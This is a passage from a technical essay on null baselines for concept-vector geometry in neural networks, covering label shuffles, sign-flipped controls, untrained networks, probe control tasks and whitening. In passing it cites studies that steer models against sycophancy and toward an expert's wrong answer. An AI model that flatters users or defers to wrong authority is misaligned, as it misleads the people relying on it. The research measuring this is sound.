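Differences of means computed with shuffled labels are noise with the same covariance structure as the layer's activations. The typical size of the cosine between two of them therefore depends on the layer's participation ratio. The researcher doesn't have to estimate a covariance matrix or draw artificial vectors.

The shuffle can also reproduce the biases that come from shared examples. Suppose a second concept vector has weights *b*ᵢ on the same pool of examples, and one shuffle rearranges the examples for both concepts. The expected dot product is (Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ) tr(*S*), so the expected cosine is approximately

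Σᵢaᵢbᵢ / √(Σᵢaᵢ² · Σᵢbᵢ²).

This is the cosine between the two lists of weights. If the two concepts share only their negative examples, it equals *n*₁/(*n*₁ + *n*₀), the value derived earlier for pure noise. If both concepts are labeled on the same examples, and each is positive for half of them, it equals the correlation between their labels. In the simplified beak-and-tail example, that correlation is 0.4, so shuffled vectors would have an average cosine of about 0.4.

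The shuffle works only if all the labels of an example move together. If the researcher shuffles each concept's labels separately, the overlap between the weights averages out and the expected cosine is zero. But if each concept has as many positive examples as there are shared negatives, the vectors from the true labels have cosines near 0.5 even in a layer that contains only noise. Compared with separate shuffles, those cosines would look like similarity between the concepts.

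The formula also holds for ridge regression and other estimators that are linear in the labels. Lei and Cooper's probes for atomic number and atomic mass had nearly identical targets, so shuffling both values together across the elements should give cosines close to 1. Their support vector regression isn't linear in the labels, so calculating the exact cosines would require retraining the probes. The shuffle would measure how much of the similarity comes from the targets alone.

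Shuffled labels can expose a problem with fitted directions that a random direction misses. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong answer. He fitted a direction for the expert's answer, edited the activations along it, and measured how the next-word probabilities changed when the model explained its choice. In the model with the largest effect, the fitted direction did better than a random direction with matched geometry in all three runs. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels by the same procedure reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on the correct labels.

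### Why noise is a limited standard

Shuffled vectors show whether the observed cosines differ from those of noise, but not how orthogonal real but unrelated concepts should be. Two real concepts can both be partly good or bad, formal or informal, or common or rare, so their vectors can share a component that noise lacks. A mean absolute cosine above the shuffled null is therefore not evidence that the network fails to separate its concepts.

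A value close to the null is just as hard to interpret. In the earlier example of declining reliability, two concepts with a true cosine of 0.6 had an observed cosine of only 0.18 in the late layer. If the participation ratio there is 30, the cosines between shuffled vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the observed cosine of this strongly related pair is within the range expected from noise.

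The lengths of the vectors help to distinguish these cases. A vector from swapped labels contains little besides error, so its squared length estimates the error term in the reliability formula. The reliability is therefore approximately

r ≈ 1 − (mean squared length of shuffled vectors) / (squared length of the real vector).

If the squared length is 7 for the shuffled vectors and 10 for the real vector, the reliability is about 0.3. If the real vector is no longer than the shuffled ones, the layer has no measurable direction for the concept, and cosines computed with that vector don't measure separation.

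This problem doesn't show up in cosines because they ignore length. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a similar problem with standardized scores. Dividing the difference between two groups by its standard deviation made the result look larger under random labels than under real ones, so the test used the raw difference.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles class labels to test whether a classifier can detect a distinction, but permutes the coordinates of the activations separately in each experimental condition to test how the directions for different distinctions are arranged. For concept vectors, the second null would have the same faults as isotropic directions. If two vectors each have coordinates that average zero, permuting each vector's coordinates independently gives cosines with a variance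 of 1/(*d* − 1), whatever the layer's covariance.

Some concept vectors are learned without labels, so there are none to shuffle. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, extracted 32,000 directions from the image model DINOv2 with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned directions. They found more strongly aligned pairs among these directions than among random ones. Their shuffled baseline rearranges the table of how often concepts are active together, so it tests co-occurrence rather than the angles between directions.

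### How much of the concept survives a sign flip

The SteerCheck experiments also compared the behavioural effect of the real steering vector with the effects of three families of 320 random vectors each: isotropic, principal-subspace and sign-randomized. Luo and colleagues scaled every vector to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, then measured how far each one shifted the model's answers away from sycophancy. The real vector had an effect of 4.23.

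| Family | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors with a larger effect than the real one | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Principal-subspace | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Sign-randomized | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the real vector's average effect passed the first two comparisons and narrowly failed the third. The isotropic comparison is the easiest to pass because isotropic vectors are almost perpendicular to the real one. Across all three families, vectors whose cosine with the real vector was about 0.3 already had 73% of its effect.

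Luo and colleagues also explain why sign-randomized vectors stay so close to the original. Let *u* be the unit vector along the average difference. The part of a shuffled vector along *u* has a standard deviation of rms(*d*ᵢ·*u*)/√*n*, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The length of the shuffled vector is about rms(‖*d*ᵢ‖)/√*n*. When we divide one by the other, √*n* cancels, and the standard deviation of the cosine with the real vector is approximately

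A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖).

For the sycophancy vector, *A* was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce this alignment, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of pairs. Across 21 combinations of dataset, Qwen model and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. The p-value is still valid despite this alignment if the labels within a pair are exchangeable under the null hypothesis.

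Because of this alignment, sign-flipped vectors keep some of the real similarity between concepts. If two concepts have a cosine *c* and alignments *A*₁ and *A*₂, their shared direction contributes about *A*₁*A*₂|*c*| to the typical cosine between their sign-flipped versions. For a real cosine of 0.6, this contribution is about 0.22 when both alignments are 0.606 and almost 0.5 when both are 0.9. If the real cosines fall with depth, the null falls too, so a comparison with it understates the change.

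Sign-flipped vectors still contain the concept, and good matching increases its share of their variance. Suppose the squared distance between two class means equals the total variance within each class. The difference between the classes then supplies 20% of the variance of label-swapped vectors and, if the pair members are otherwise independent, 33% of the variance of sign-flipped ones. If matching removes three quarters of the noise, the latter share rises to 67%. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting the average difference from each pair's difference before flipping the signs. The resulting vectors contain the noise without the concept, but the procedure then simulates noise and is no longer an exact permutation test.

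*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied sign-flipped controls to seven behaviours in four language models. On average, the real steering vectors changed the behaviour scores by 0.124 in the intended direction, and the controls changed them by almost nothing. The controls' average is less informative than it seems, because a sign-flipped vector is as likely to point away from the concept as towards it, so opposite effects tend to cancel. The spread of the effects would be more informative, but Raj drew only 20 controls per setting, which makes 0.048 the smallest possible p-value. He treats his comparisons with the controls' upper tail as descriptive.

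### Four controls for curves across layers

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their measurements included how tightly prompts about animals, vehicles or emotions cluster at each layer. Their convergence index is the average distance from a category's prompts to those outside it, minus the average distance within the category. This index rises from near zero in the early layers to a peak between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model. They used four controls.

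With random category labels, the peak dropped to 0.02 or 0.03. Random labels make the two average distances equal in expectation regardless of the geometry, so the null value of this index is zero at every layer. Mean absolute cosine has no fixed null value. Pandey and colleagues describe this control as one permutation with a fixed seed, out of more than five trillion ways to divide 30 prompts into three labelled groups of ten. The drop is large, but one permutation can't show how much the index varies by chance.

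The second control used untrained models. In the trained models, the paths of reasoning prompts through the layers turned more sharply than those of simple rewordings, by 0.44 to 0.54 radians on average. In the untrained models, the differences between prompt types were below 0.05 radians. The cosine between a prompt's activations in neighbouring layers stayed above 0.92 in the untrained models, whereas in the trained models it went through three distinct phases.

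Shuffling the order of the layers removed both the steady rise of the convergence index and the gradual separation between two meanings of an ambiguous word, such as the river and savings meanings of "bank". But shuffling would disrupt any smooth curve, including one caused by growing width or noise. The control confirms that the values depend on depth, but it doesn't identify the cause.

Finally, Pandey and colleagues repeated their plots with three methods of projecting the activations into fewer dimensions, and the three phases remained. But they had computed the phases from the full activations, so the projections could not have affected them. Another reason to check the result for ambiguous words independently is that, according to the text, the distance between the two meanings grows 5.6-fold in GPT-2, while the caption of the corresponding figure gives a ratio of 6.5 "in mock data".

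A random-label control also can't show that training produced the structure. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* compared how different image encoders arrange the same words. Every comparison, including those that involved an untrained encoder, scored higher than all of its permutations.

### Control tasks for probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, an influential early use of random labels in probing, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe reveals structure in the activations or has just learned the task itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by recognizing individual words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

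A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang also found that the control can reverse a comparison between layers. For the linear probe, their figures imply the following control accuracies:

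| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has the higher accuracy, but layer 2 has the higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relies more on word identity in layer 1, where word identity is easier to read. Using the same baseline for both layers would have hidden this difference.

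A control task gives each word one random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so a probe can still learn something that carries over to new sentences. An ordinary label shuffle removes that regularity by labeling each occurrence separately. A control task would suit Lei and Cooper's data, in which 50 chemical elements recur in 11 templates. Each element would get one random value per attribute and keep it in every template, so the resulting probe vectors would reflect the elements' identity but not their properties.

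*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because giving each word one fixed, random label can create a fairly trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language, where many words are ambiguous. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations, which accounts for the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy. According to the paper, this measure doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity.

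*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially for all three probing methods it tested when a random model replaced the trained one. How well a probe learns random labels therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so subtracting control accuracy can remove a real difference between representations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still applies control tasks to part-of-speech tagging, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy.

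## Untrained networks

To find out whether training produced the geometry of a network's activations, researchers repeat the measurement on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Even without training, the angles between inputs change systematically with depth. The inputs become more orthogonal in some architectures and less orthogonal in others.

An untrained network's activations still depend on its input, so its concept vectors are not pure noise. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that probes on the residual stream of the language model Pythia-1B reached 94% accuracy, compared with 84% for probes on a copy with random weights. Random layers preserve much of what distinguishes one text from another, such as the words each one contains.

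### Batch normalization

Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values across a batch (a group of inputs processed together) so that every unit has the same spread. Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, proved that in networks with random weights, this step makes the representations of different inputs more orthogonal from layer to layer.

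Their network alternates random Gaussian weight matrices with batch normalization and has no nonlinear activation function. Let *H* be the matrix whose *n* columns are the activations of *n* inputs at a layer of width *d*. The orthogonality gap is

V(H) = ‖HᵀH/‖H‖² − I/n‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and *I* is the identity matrix. The entries of *H*ᵀ*H* are the dot products between the inputs' activations, so the gap is zero when all inputs are orthogonal and equally long. For inputs of equal length, *V*² is (1 − 1/*n*) times their mean squared cosine. The theorem bounds the expected gap after ℓ + 1 layers:

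E[V] ≤ 2(1 − 2α/3)^ℓ + 3n/(α√d).

The first term shrinks exponentially with depth, and the second is a floor that gets lower as the network gets wider. The theorem assumes that the smallest singular value of *H* is at least α at every layer, so no input's activations come close to being a weighted sum of the others'. Daneshmand and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work, which supports it when the width is at least on the order of *n*². They also omit the batch-mean subtraction used in ordinary batch normalization.

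Two inputs of equal length are enough to see why the cosines fall. If their cosine is 0.99, they share a large component and differ by a small one. Each unit in the next layer receives a random mixture of the two components. Batch normalization then divides each unit's two values by their joint size. This amplifies the units in which the shared component happens to be small, and in those units the difference between the inputs dominates. For a very wide network, the formula in the proof implies that a cosine *c* becomes *c*′ in the next layer, with

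(1 − c′)/(1 + c′) = √((1 − c)/(1 + c)).

The cosine therefore falls from 0.99 to 0.87, 0.58, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08 in the next five layers, without any training.

Daneshmand and colleagues also tracked the absolute cosine between two inputs through networks only 32 units wide, with 20 runs for each kind of network. Inputs that started out highly correlated became increasingly orthogonal with batch normalization, while inputs that started out perfectly orthogonal became increasingly aligned in plain random networks. The theorem guarantees nothing at this width because, for two inputs, its second term alone is at least 1.5, while the gap can't exceed 0.71. The experiment therefore shows that the effect also occurs in networks too narrow for the theorem to guarantee it.

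In further runs, the gap fell exponentially for about 20 layers and then fluctuated around a small constant roughly proportional to *d*^−0.46. This is close to the 1/√*d* scaling of isotropic random vectors, so the inputs approach the orthogonality of random vectors. The contrast with plain networks also held for 30-layer networks with the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. For such functions, however, Daneshmand and colleagues conjecture only that the dot products settle near fixed values, which may not be zero.

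Running an untrained network in evaluation mode can remove the effect from the baseline. In this mode, common libraries apply batch normalization using averages collected during training rather than statistics from the current batch. In a new network these averages still have their default values, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so normalization does almost nothing and the network behaves like one without it. Researchers can avoid this by first running a few batches through the network in training mode.

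### Plain networks and transformers

For plain networks, the theory of signal propagation predicts how the cosine between two inputs changes with depth. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows that in a very wide random network, the cosine at one layer determines the cosine at the next. In the notation of *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), the covariance between inputs *a* and *b* follows

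q_ab = σ_w² E[φ(u_a) φ(u_b)] + σ_b².

Here σ_w² and σ_b² set the variance of the random weights and biases, φ is the activation function, and *u*_a and *u*_b are the normally distributed values that a unit in the previous layer receives for the two inputs. Dividing *q*_ab by √(*q*_aa *q*_bb) gives the cosine. Applying the rule repeatedly brings the cosine to a fixed point *c**.

The outcome depends on χ, the slope of this rule at a cosine of 1. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) describes the three cases:

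| Regime | Slope | What happens to two different inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | χ < 1 | They align exponentially fast |
| Critical | χ = 1 | They approach the fixed point slowly |
| Chaotic | χ > 1 | Every pair tends towards the same cosine, which is below 1 and may be zero |

Random weights and nonlinear functions make inputs less alike, while biases make them more alike by adding the same values to every input. Networks with ReLU, the usual weight scale and no biases are critical. In these networks, two orthogonal inputs have cosines of 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 in the next four layers, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so all activations share a positive mean.

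Transformers add attention, which updates each token with a weighted average of other tokens. If a random attention layer weights all tokens about equally, every token receives nearly the same average. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) uses the term rank collapse for the extreme case in which all tokens have identical activations. Attention layers alone produce it extremely quickly, but sufficiently strong residual connections prevent it in a random BERT model. According to *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), the correlation measure analysed in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) came close to 1 after 12 layers, but dropout (randomly switching off units) or smaller block outputs keep it lower. An untrained baseline therefore depends on settings that papers may not report.

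Activations from separate texts also converge. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, ran 2,000 random-token sequences through an untrained 12-layer GPT-2-style model, compared their last-token activations at each layer, and found that the activations contracted towards a common direction. They attribute this to asymmetric activation functions, which give all sequences a shared component, and to attention, which amplifies that component.

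### From inputs to concept vectors

These results describe angles between inputs, and concept vectors are differences between inputs or groups of inputs. Take four inputs of equal length and let *c*₁₃ be the cosine between the first and the third, and so on. The cosine between the difference of inputs 1 and 2 and the difference of inputs 3 and 4 is

(c₁₃ − c₁₄ − c₂₃ + c₂₄) / (2√((1 − c₁₂)(1 − c₃₄))).

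If all the inputs have cosines of 0.95 with one another, the numerator is zero and the two differences are perpendicular, just as they are when all the inputs are orthogonal. Alignment between inputs therefore doesn't imply alignment between concept vectors. The exception is when two concept vectors share an input. The formula then gives a cosine of 0.5, as it does for shared negative examples.

Depth can still affect how reliably concept vectors are estimated. According to *Deep Information Propagation*, once cosines are near the fixed point, their distance from it shrinks by a constant factor per layer. This applies to pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes. Differences between exact class means therefore get shorter, but the angles between them stay the same. In the ordered regime, the scatter within each class shrinks by the same factor, so vectors estimated from a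 sample remain equally reliable with depth. In the chaotic regime, the scatter stays large while the differences between class means vanish, so the estimated vectors become noise.

In an early layer of a chaotic network, two concepts might again have a true cosine of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9, which gives an observed cosine of 0.54. If the squared length of the true vectors falls by 30% per layer and the noise stays constant, then ten layers later the reliability is 0.20 and the observed cosine is 0.12. The network has only lost the concepts, but the lower cosine looks like growing separation. Batch normalization can have the same effect because it can make the representations of all inputs nearly orthogonal, so that members of one class are hardly more alike than members of different classes. Split-half reliability would reveal the loss in both cases.

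Limited numerical precision can cause a similar error. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes networks in which signals shrink with depth and the correlations between inputs suddenly drop to zero after a few dozen layers, only because the computer stores numbers with limited precision. Subtracting nearly identical activations can also leave few accurate digits. Computing concept vectors for untrained networks in high precision is therefore safer.

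### Variants of the untrained baseline

"Untrained" can refer to several different networks, and each keeps something different from the trained one.

| Variant | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialization | Architecture and initial weight scale | Everything learned |
| Redrawn weights | Mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | The pattern of weights within each matrix |
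| Random blocks under trained embeddings | Learned vectors for individual tokens | Learned processing in the layers |
| Permuted weights | The exact weight values of each layer | Their arrangement |
| Early checkpoint | The network's own starting point and its first updates | Most of training |

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several Pythia models and on random versions of them. Some random versions used a fresh initialization, and others had their weights redrawn, either including or excluding the embeddings. Common quality scores were often similar for trained and random networks. Features in the random versions tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

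Keeping the trained embeddings but randomizing the blocks helps show where a trend comes from. Trained embeddings already place related words near each other, so concept vectors can be similar before the first block. If the cosines between them fall equally with trained and random blocks, the trend doesn't require trained blocks. If they fall only with trained blocks, the embeddings alone can't explain the trend.

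Whether permuted weights can serve as a null depends on which weights are permuted. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reorders the units of each hidden layer, moving their incoming and outgoing weights together. The network still computes the same function, and every cosine within a layer stays the same, so this reordering is useless as a null. Permuting only the incoming or only the outgoing weights breaks the connections between units. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) did this to the final weight matrices of selected networks, which changed the prediction on a median of 86.9% of random inputs. For concept vectors, the permutation has to come before the layer where they are measured, because changing the final matrix leaves all hidden activations unchanged.

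Permuting whole columns of a weight matrix preserves its singular values, which determine how unevenly it stretches different directions, while shuffling individual entries preserves only the set of entry values. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) shuffled weights within layers after 500 and 2,000 training steps, then continued training. Performance dropped to what the original initialization achieved, so the early gains depended on how the weights were arranged.

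An early checkpoint may already contain the structure that an untrained baseline is supposed to lack. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that word categories emerge in one part of Pythia-160M mostly between training steps 128 and 1,000, within the first 1% of training. Step 0, where available, is therefore a better baseline than step 1,000.

### The objection about activation scale

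Multiplying all the activations at a layer by the same number doesn't affect cosines. This partly answers the common objection that a freshly initialized network makes a poor null because its activations have unrealistic sizes. Relative sizes inside the network still matter, especially the size of each layer's update compared with the rest of the residual stream.

Suppose a network makes 24 updates, each perpendicular to the embedding and to all earlier updates. If each update is a tenth as long as the embedding, the embedding still accounts for 81% of the squared length at the end, so the angles between concept vectors can change little with depth. That share falls to 4% if each update is as long as the embedding, and the angles can then change almost completely. Two random networks can therefore have very different depth profiles, and a freshly initialized network may have a flat profile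 only because its updates are small.

Heap and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection. In their measurements, networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained networks more closely than fresh initializations did, particularly in the size of the autoencoder activations in larger models. They suspect this is because their redrawing procedure preserves the size of the trained weights, which can change a great deal during training. Their scores don't measure angles between concept vectors, but the difference in weight size could affect those angles too.

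Redrawing the weights at matched variance only partly addresses the objection, because it doesn't reproduce each matrix's singular values or the extreme coordinates that dominate some trained activations. Training also changes the scale of the weights, so a baseline that copies this scale includes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. The sensible solution is to report both a fresh initialization and a scale-matched variant. If the trained curve falls more steeply than both, weight scale alone is unlikely to explain the trend. If it falls more steeply than the fresh initialization but not the scale-matched variant, the change in weight scale may be enough.

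### Comparing slopes over several seeds

To compare a trained and an untrained network, the researcher computes the same depth profile for both, with the same concepts, examples and estimation method, and fits a line to each profile. The difference between the two slopes estimates how much training contributed to the trend. In an invented example, the difference looks like this:

| Network | Early mean absolute cosine | Late mean absolute cosine | Change |
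|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Untrained, average of 20 seeds | 0.28 | 0.18 | −0.10 |

Half of the decline in the trained network also occurs with random weights. If the effects of architecture and training are additive, the other half can be attributed to training. They may not be additive, because a curve already near the random floor can't fall much further.

The trained network can also have a steeper slope without any extra separation in its late layers. If its curve went from 0.40 to 0.18 and the untrained network's went from 0.28 to 0.18, training would have made the concepts more similar in the early layers without changing their similarity in the late ones. A comparison of slopes alone would wrongly suggest that training had made the late vectors more orthogonal, so both curves should appear in the same plot.

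Unlike the covariance-matched null, a comparison with an untrained network can detect that training made the activations spread more evenly. If the similarity between concept vectors falls faster with depth in the trained network than in the untrained one, but stays close to the trained network's own matched null, this suggests that training changed the whole space, with no special effect on the chosen concepts.

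A single random network is not enough, because the result depends on the seed, the number that determines the random weights. In Li and colleagues' untrained GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion parameters, one seed made token 23062 the most frequent prediction at every sequence length they tested, while another seed favoured token 20694, so the preferred direction depends on the initialization. Researchers should compute the cosines separately for each seed and then average them, because concept vectors from different seeds have unrelated coordinates and averaging the vectors themselves would be meaningless.

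Measuring the slope in untrained networks with different seeds also gives a null distribution. With the same p-value formula as for label shuffles, a threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19 seeds. These runs take little compute because they need no training. But they show only how much untrained networks vary, and a result from one trained network may not hold for another trained from a different seed.

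The baseline should have the same architecture as the trained network, because geometry present at initialization can persist through training. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) measured how often two networks place the same examples near each other. Across pairs of model families, agreement between randomly initialized networks correlated with agreement after training, at 0.69 for vision models and 0.91 for text models.

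### How much training changes the starting geometry

Recent studies differ on whether training moves vectors away from their random starting point. *An Empirical Audit of Input Encoders for Multi-Channel Signal Transformers* (Lehtinen, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that it can. Lehtinen trained small transformers to predict a quantity from four simultaneous signals. Each model multiplies every signal by a separate 64-dimensional weight vector and adds the results, so the signals are easier to separate if the four vectors are orthogonal.

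At initialization, the mean absolute cosine between these vectors was 0.109, close to the 0.100 expected for random directions. After training it was 0.042. It fell in all 20 networks, by an average of 0.068 (95% confidence interval 0.054 to 0.080). Comparing each network with its own initial weights matters because four vectors form only six pairs, so the initial values varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.032. A single trained network at 0.042 would be only about two standard deviations below the random expectation.

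An orthogonality penalty reduced the mean further, to 0.010, but didn't improve the predictions. With 16 signals and a nonlinear encoder, the trained vectors had a mean of 0.105, about the random value, and the most closely aligned pair had a cosine of 0.46 on average. Training therefore doesn't always reduce the mean below the random value. Lehtinen's vectors are input weights at a single point in the network, so they can't show a trend with depth.

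Token embeddings change much less during training. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) examined the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in dozens of language models. In many of them, the distribution was still tightly centred near zero, much as at random initialization. Training had shifted it slightly upwards and added a tail of related pairs, such as "cat" and "cats". Near-orthogonality in these models comes mostly from random initialization in a high-dimensional space, so it is weak evidence that training separated the embeddings.

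Guha also found a second group of models whose average cosine was far above zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all of them use one matrix for both input embeddings and output scores. In these models, training apparently made the embeddings less orthogonal. Guha hypothesizes that the near-orthogonality of the first group extends to directions in later layers.

He and colleagues tracked the readout, or unembedding matrix, through training. This matrix has one row per token and turns the last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. For each of 35 categories from the dictionary database WordNet, such as nouns for animals, they trained probes to predict from a token's row whether the token belonged to the category. In Pythia-160M, the median balanced accuracy rose from 0.499 (chance level) at step 0 to 0.874 at the end of training.

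Each category had two nulls, one from random sets of tokens with similar properties and one from labels shuffled among similar tokens. By training step 512, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both nulls, and by step 1,000 all 35 did. This is good evidence that training created the category structure. But these results measure how well a probe can recognize categories, and a category can become easier to recognize without its vector becoming more orthogonal to the others.

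The starting value of 0.499 also contrasts with the 84% accuracy of probes on the activations of a randomly initialized Pythia-1B. The rows of the readout start as independent random vectors, so they contain no information about the tokens' meanings, but activations reflect structure in the text even at step 0. Claims about concept vectors computed from activations therefore require an untrained baseline measured at every layer.

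## Arbitrary and matched concepts as the comparison

Researchers can also build a baseline by replacing the concepts instead of the network, which is what an untrained baseline replaces. The trained network, the layers and the estimation method stay the same. The replacement concepts can be arbitrary, such as categories made of randomly chosen words, or matched, meaning real concepts that resemble the original ones in sample size, wording and other respects that affect cosines. If the replacements become just as orthogonal with depth, the trend is not specific to the original concepts.

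### A claim about parent and child concepts

A dispute over word categories shows how much the result depends on the choice of replacement concepts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the unembedding matrix of Gemma-2B, which has 256,000 rows of 2,048 numbers. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, and estimated a vector for each category with a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

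Their theory starts from what a good concept vector should do. Adding the vector for "animal" to the last hidden state should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't change the odds between a mammal word and a bird word. This requires every animal word to have the same dot product with the animal vector. With suitably scaled vectors ℓ, it follows that

ℓ_parent · (ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) = 0.

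Under the theory, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement. The child's vector contains the parent's, so the two are not orthogonal. Siblings such as mammals and birds also share the animal component, and Park and colleagues find substantial cosines between siblings. A network that fitted the theory perfectly would therefore have a mean absolute cosine well above the random floor for any set of related categories.

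In Gemma, the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector is close to zero for most categories, and the results for LLaMA-3-8B are similar. Park and colleagues also added the plant-to-animal vector to the hidden state. The log-odds between plant and animal words changed by 5.1 on average, while those between mammal and reptile words changed by −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2 over word pairs. The change in log-odds equals the dot product between the added vector and the difference between the two words' unembedding rows, so this result is not independent evidence for the geometry.

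### What whitening does to angles

Before estimating any vectors, Park and colleagues whitened the rows of the matrix. If γ(*y*) is the row for token *y*, the whitened row is

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where E[γ] is the average row and Cov(γ) is the covariance of the rows. Afterwards the rows vary equally in all directions, and their coordinates are uncorrelated.

The original coordinates have no special status because, as in the hidden layers, an invertible linear map of the rows changes the angles but not the model's predictions, provided that the hidden state undergoes the matching inverse map. Park and colleagues therefore choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, should be orthogonal, and estimate them by whitening.

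Whitening can move a cosine in either direction. Suppose the variance is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so that whitening divides the first coordinate by 3:

| Original vectors | Original cosine | Whitened vectors | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.8 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | (0.33, 1) and (0.33, −1) | −0.8 |

Whitening makes two vectors more orthogonal if they are aligned because both follow the dominant axis, but it can also make vectors that were orthogonal in the original coordinates strongly opposed. A report of orthogonality therefore has to specify the coordinates. When Park and colleagues repeated their analysis with centred but unwhitened rows, the parent–child cosines were no longer close to zero.

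Whitening each layer separately prevents changes in the participation ratio from producing a trend in the depth profile. Random vectors with the layer's own covariance become isotropic after whitening, so the covariance-matched null is the same at every layer if the width is constant.

However, whitening needs many more examples than dimensions. If a researcher whitens *n* activations in a layer of width *d*, and *n* is no larger than *d*, all the whitened activations end up equally far from one another. Differences of means computed from non-overlapping groups of these examples are then exactly orthogonal, whatever the labels and whatever the network. With more examples the effect weakens but doesn't vanish: for arbitrary, non-overlapping groups, the mean squared cosine is about

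(1 − d/n)/d

instead of the usual 1/*d*. With 4,096 examples at a width of 2,048, it is half the isotropic value. Six arbitrary concept vectors would then pass the earlier test for being more orthogonal than random about half the time. Estimating the covariance from a large separate set of texts avoids the problem. A label shuffle also accounts for it if the shuffled vectors go through the same whitening. In Gemma's unembedding matrix, the rows outnumber the dimensions by 125 to 1, so this particular artefact is negligible there.

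### Nonsense categories give the same plots

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the original code on six emotions, each with a list of words, and on five nonsense categories, each with about 100 unrelated objects such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". The plots looked much like those for animals. They also found similar plots after replacing the unembedding matrix with a random one, so the pattern requires neither meaningful categories nor training.

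The plots were already weak evidence. They project the words onto a plane defined by two concept vectors, such as those for "animal" and "mammal". A reader of the critique pointed out in a comment that the mammal words also help define the animal vector, so they must lie on the positive side of both axes. The same reader noticed that the original code appears to make the second axis perpendicular to the first before plotting, so the axes would meet at a right angle whatever the angle between the concept vectors.

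Golechha and colleagues explain the pattern with a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, in a space with six dimensions. They assume that whitening makes the six token vectors exactly orthogonal, so each can have an axis to itself. They then invent a hierarchy. Tokens *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs", and *d*, *e* and *f* are "rubes". Among the bleggs, *a* is a "lant", *b* is a "nant" and *c* is a "blip". With the scaling that Park and colleagues use, the vectors are:

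| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| Blegg | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) |
| Rube | (0, 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| Lant | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Nant | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

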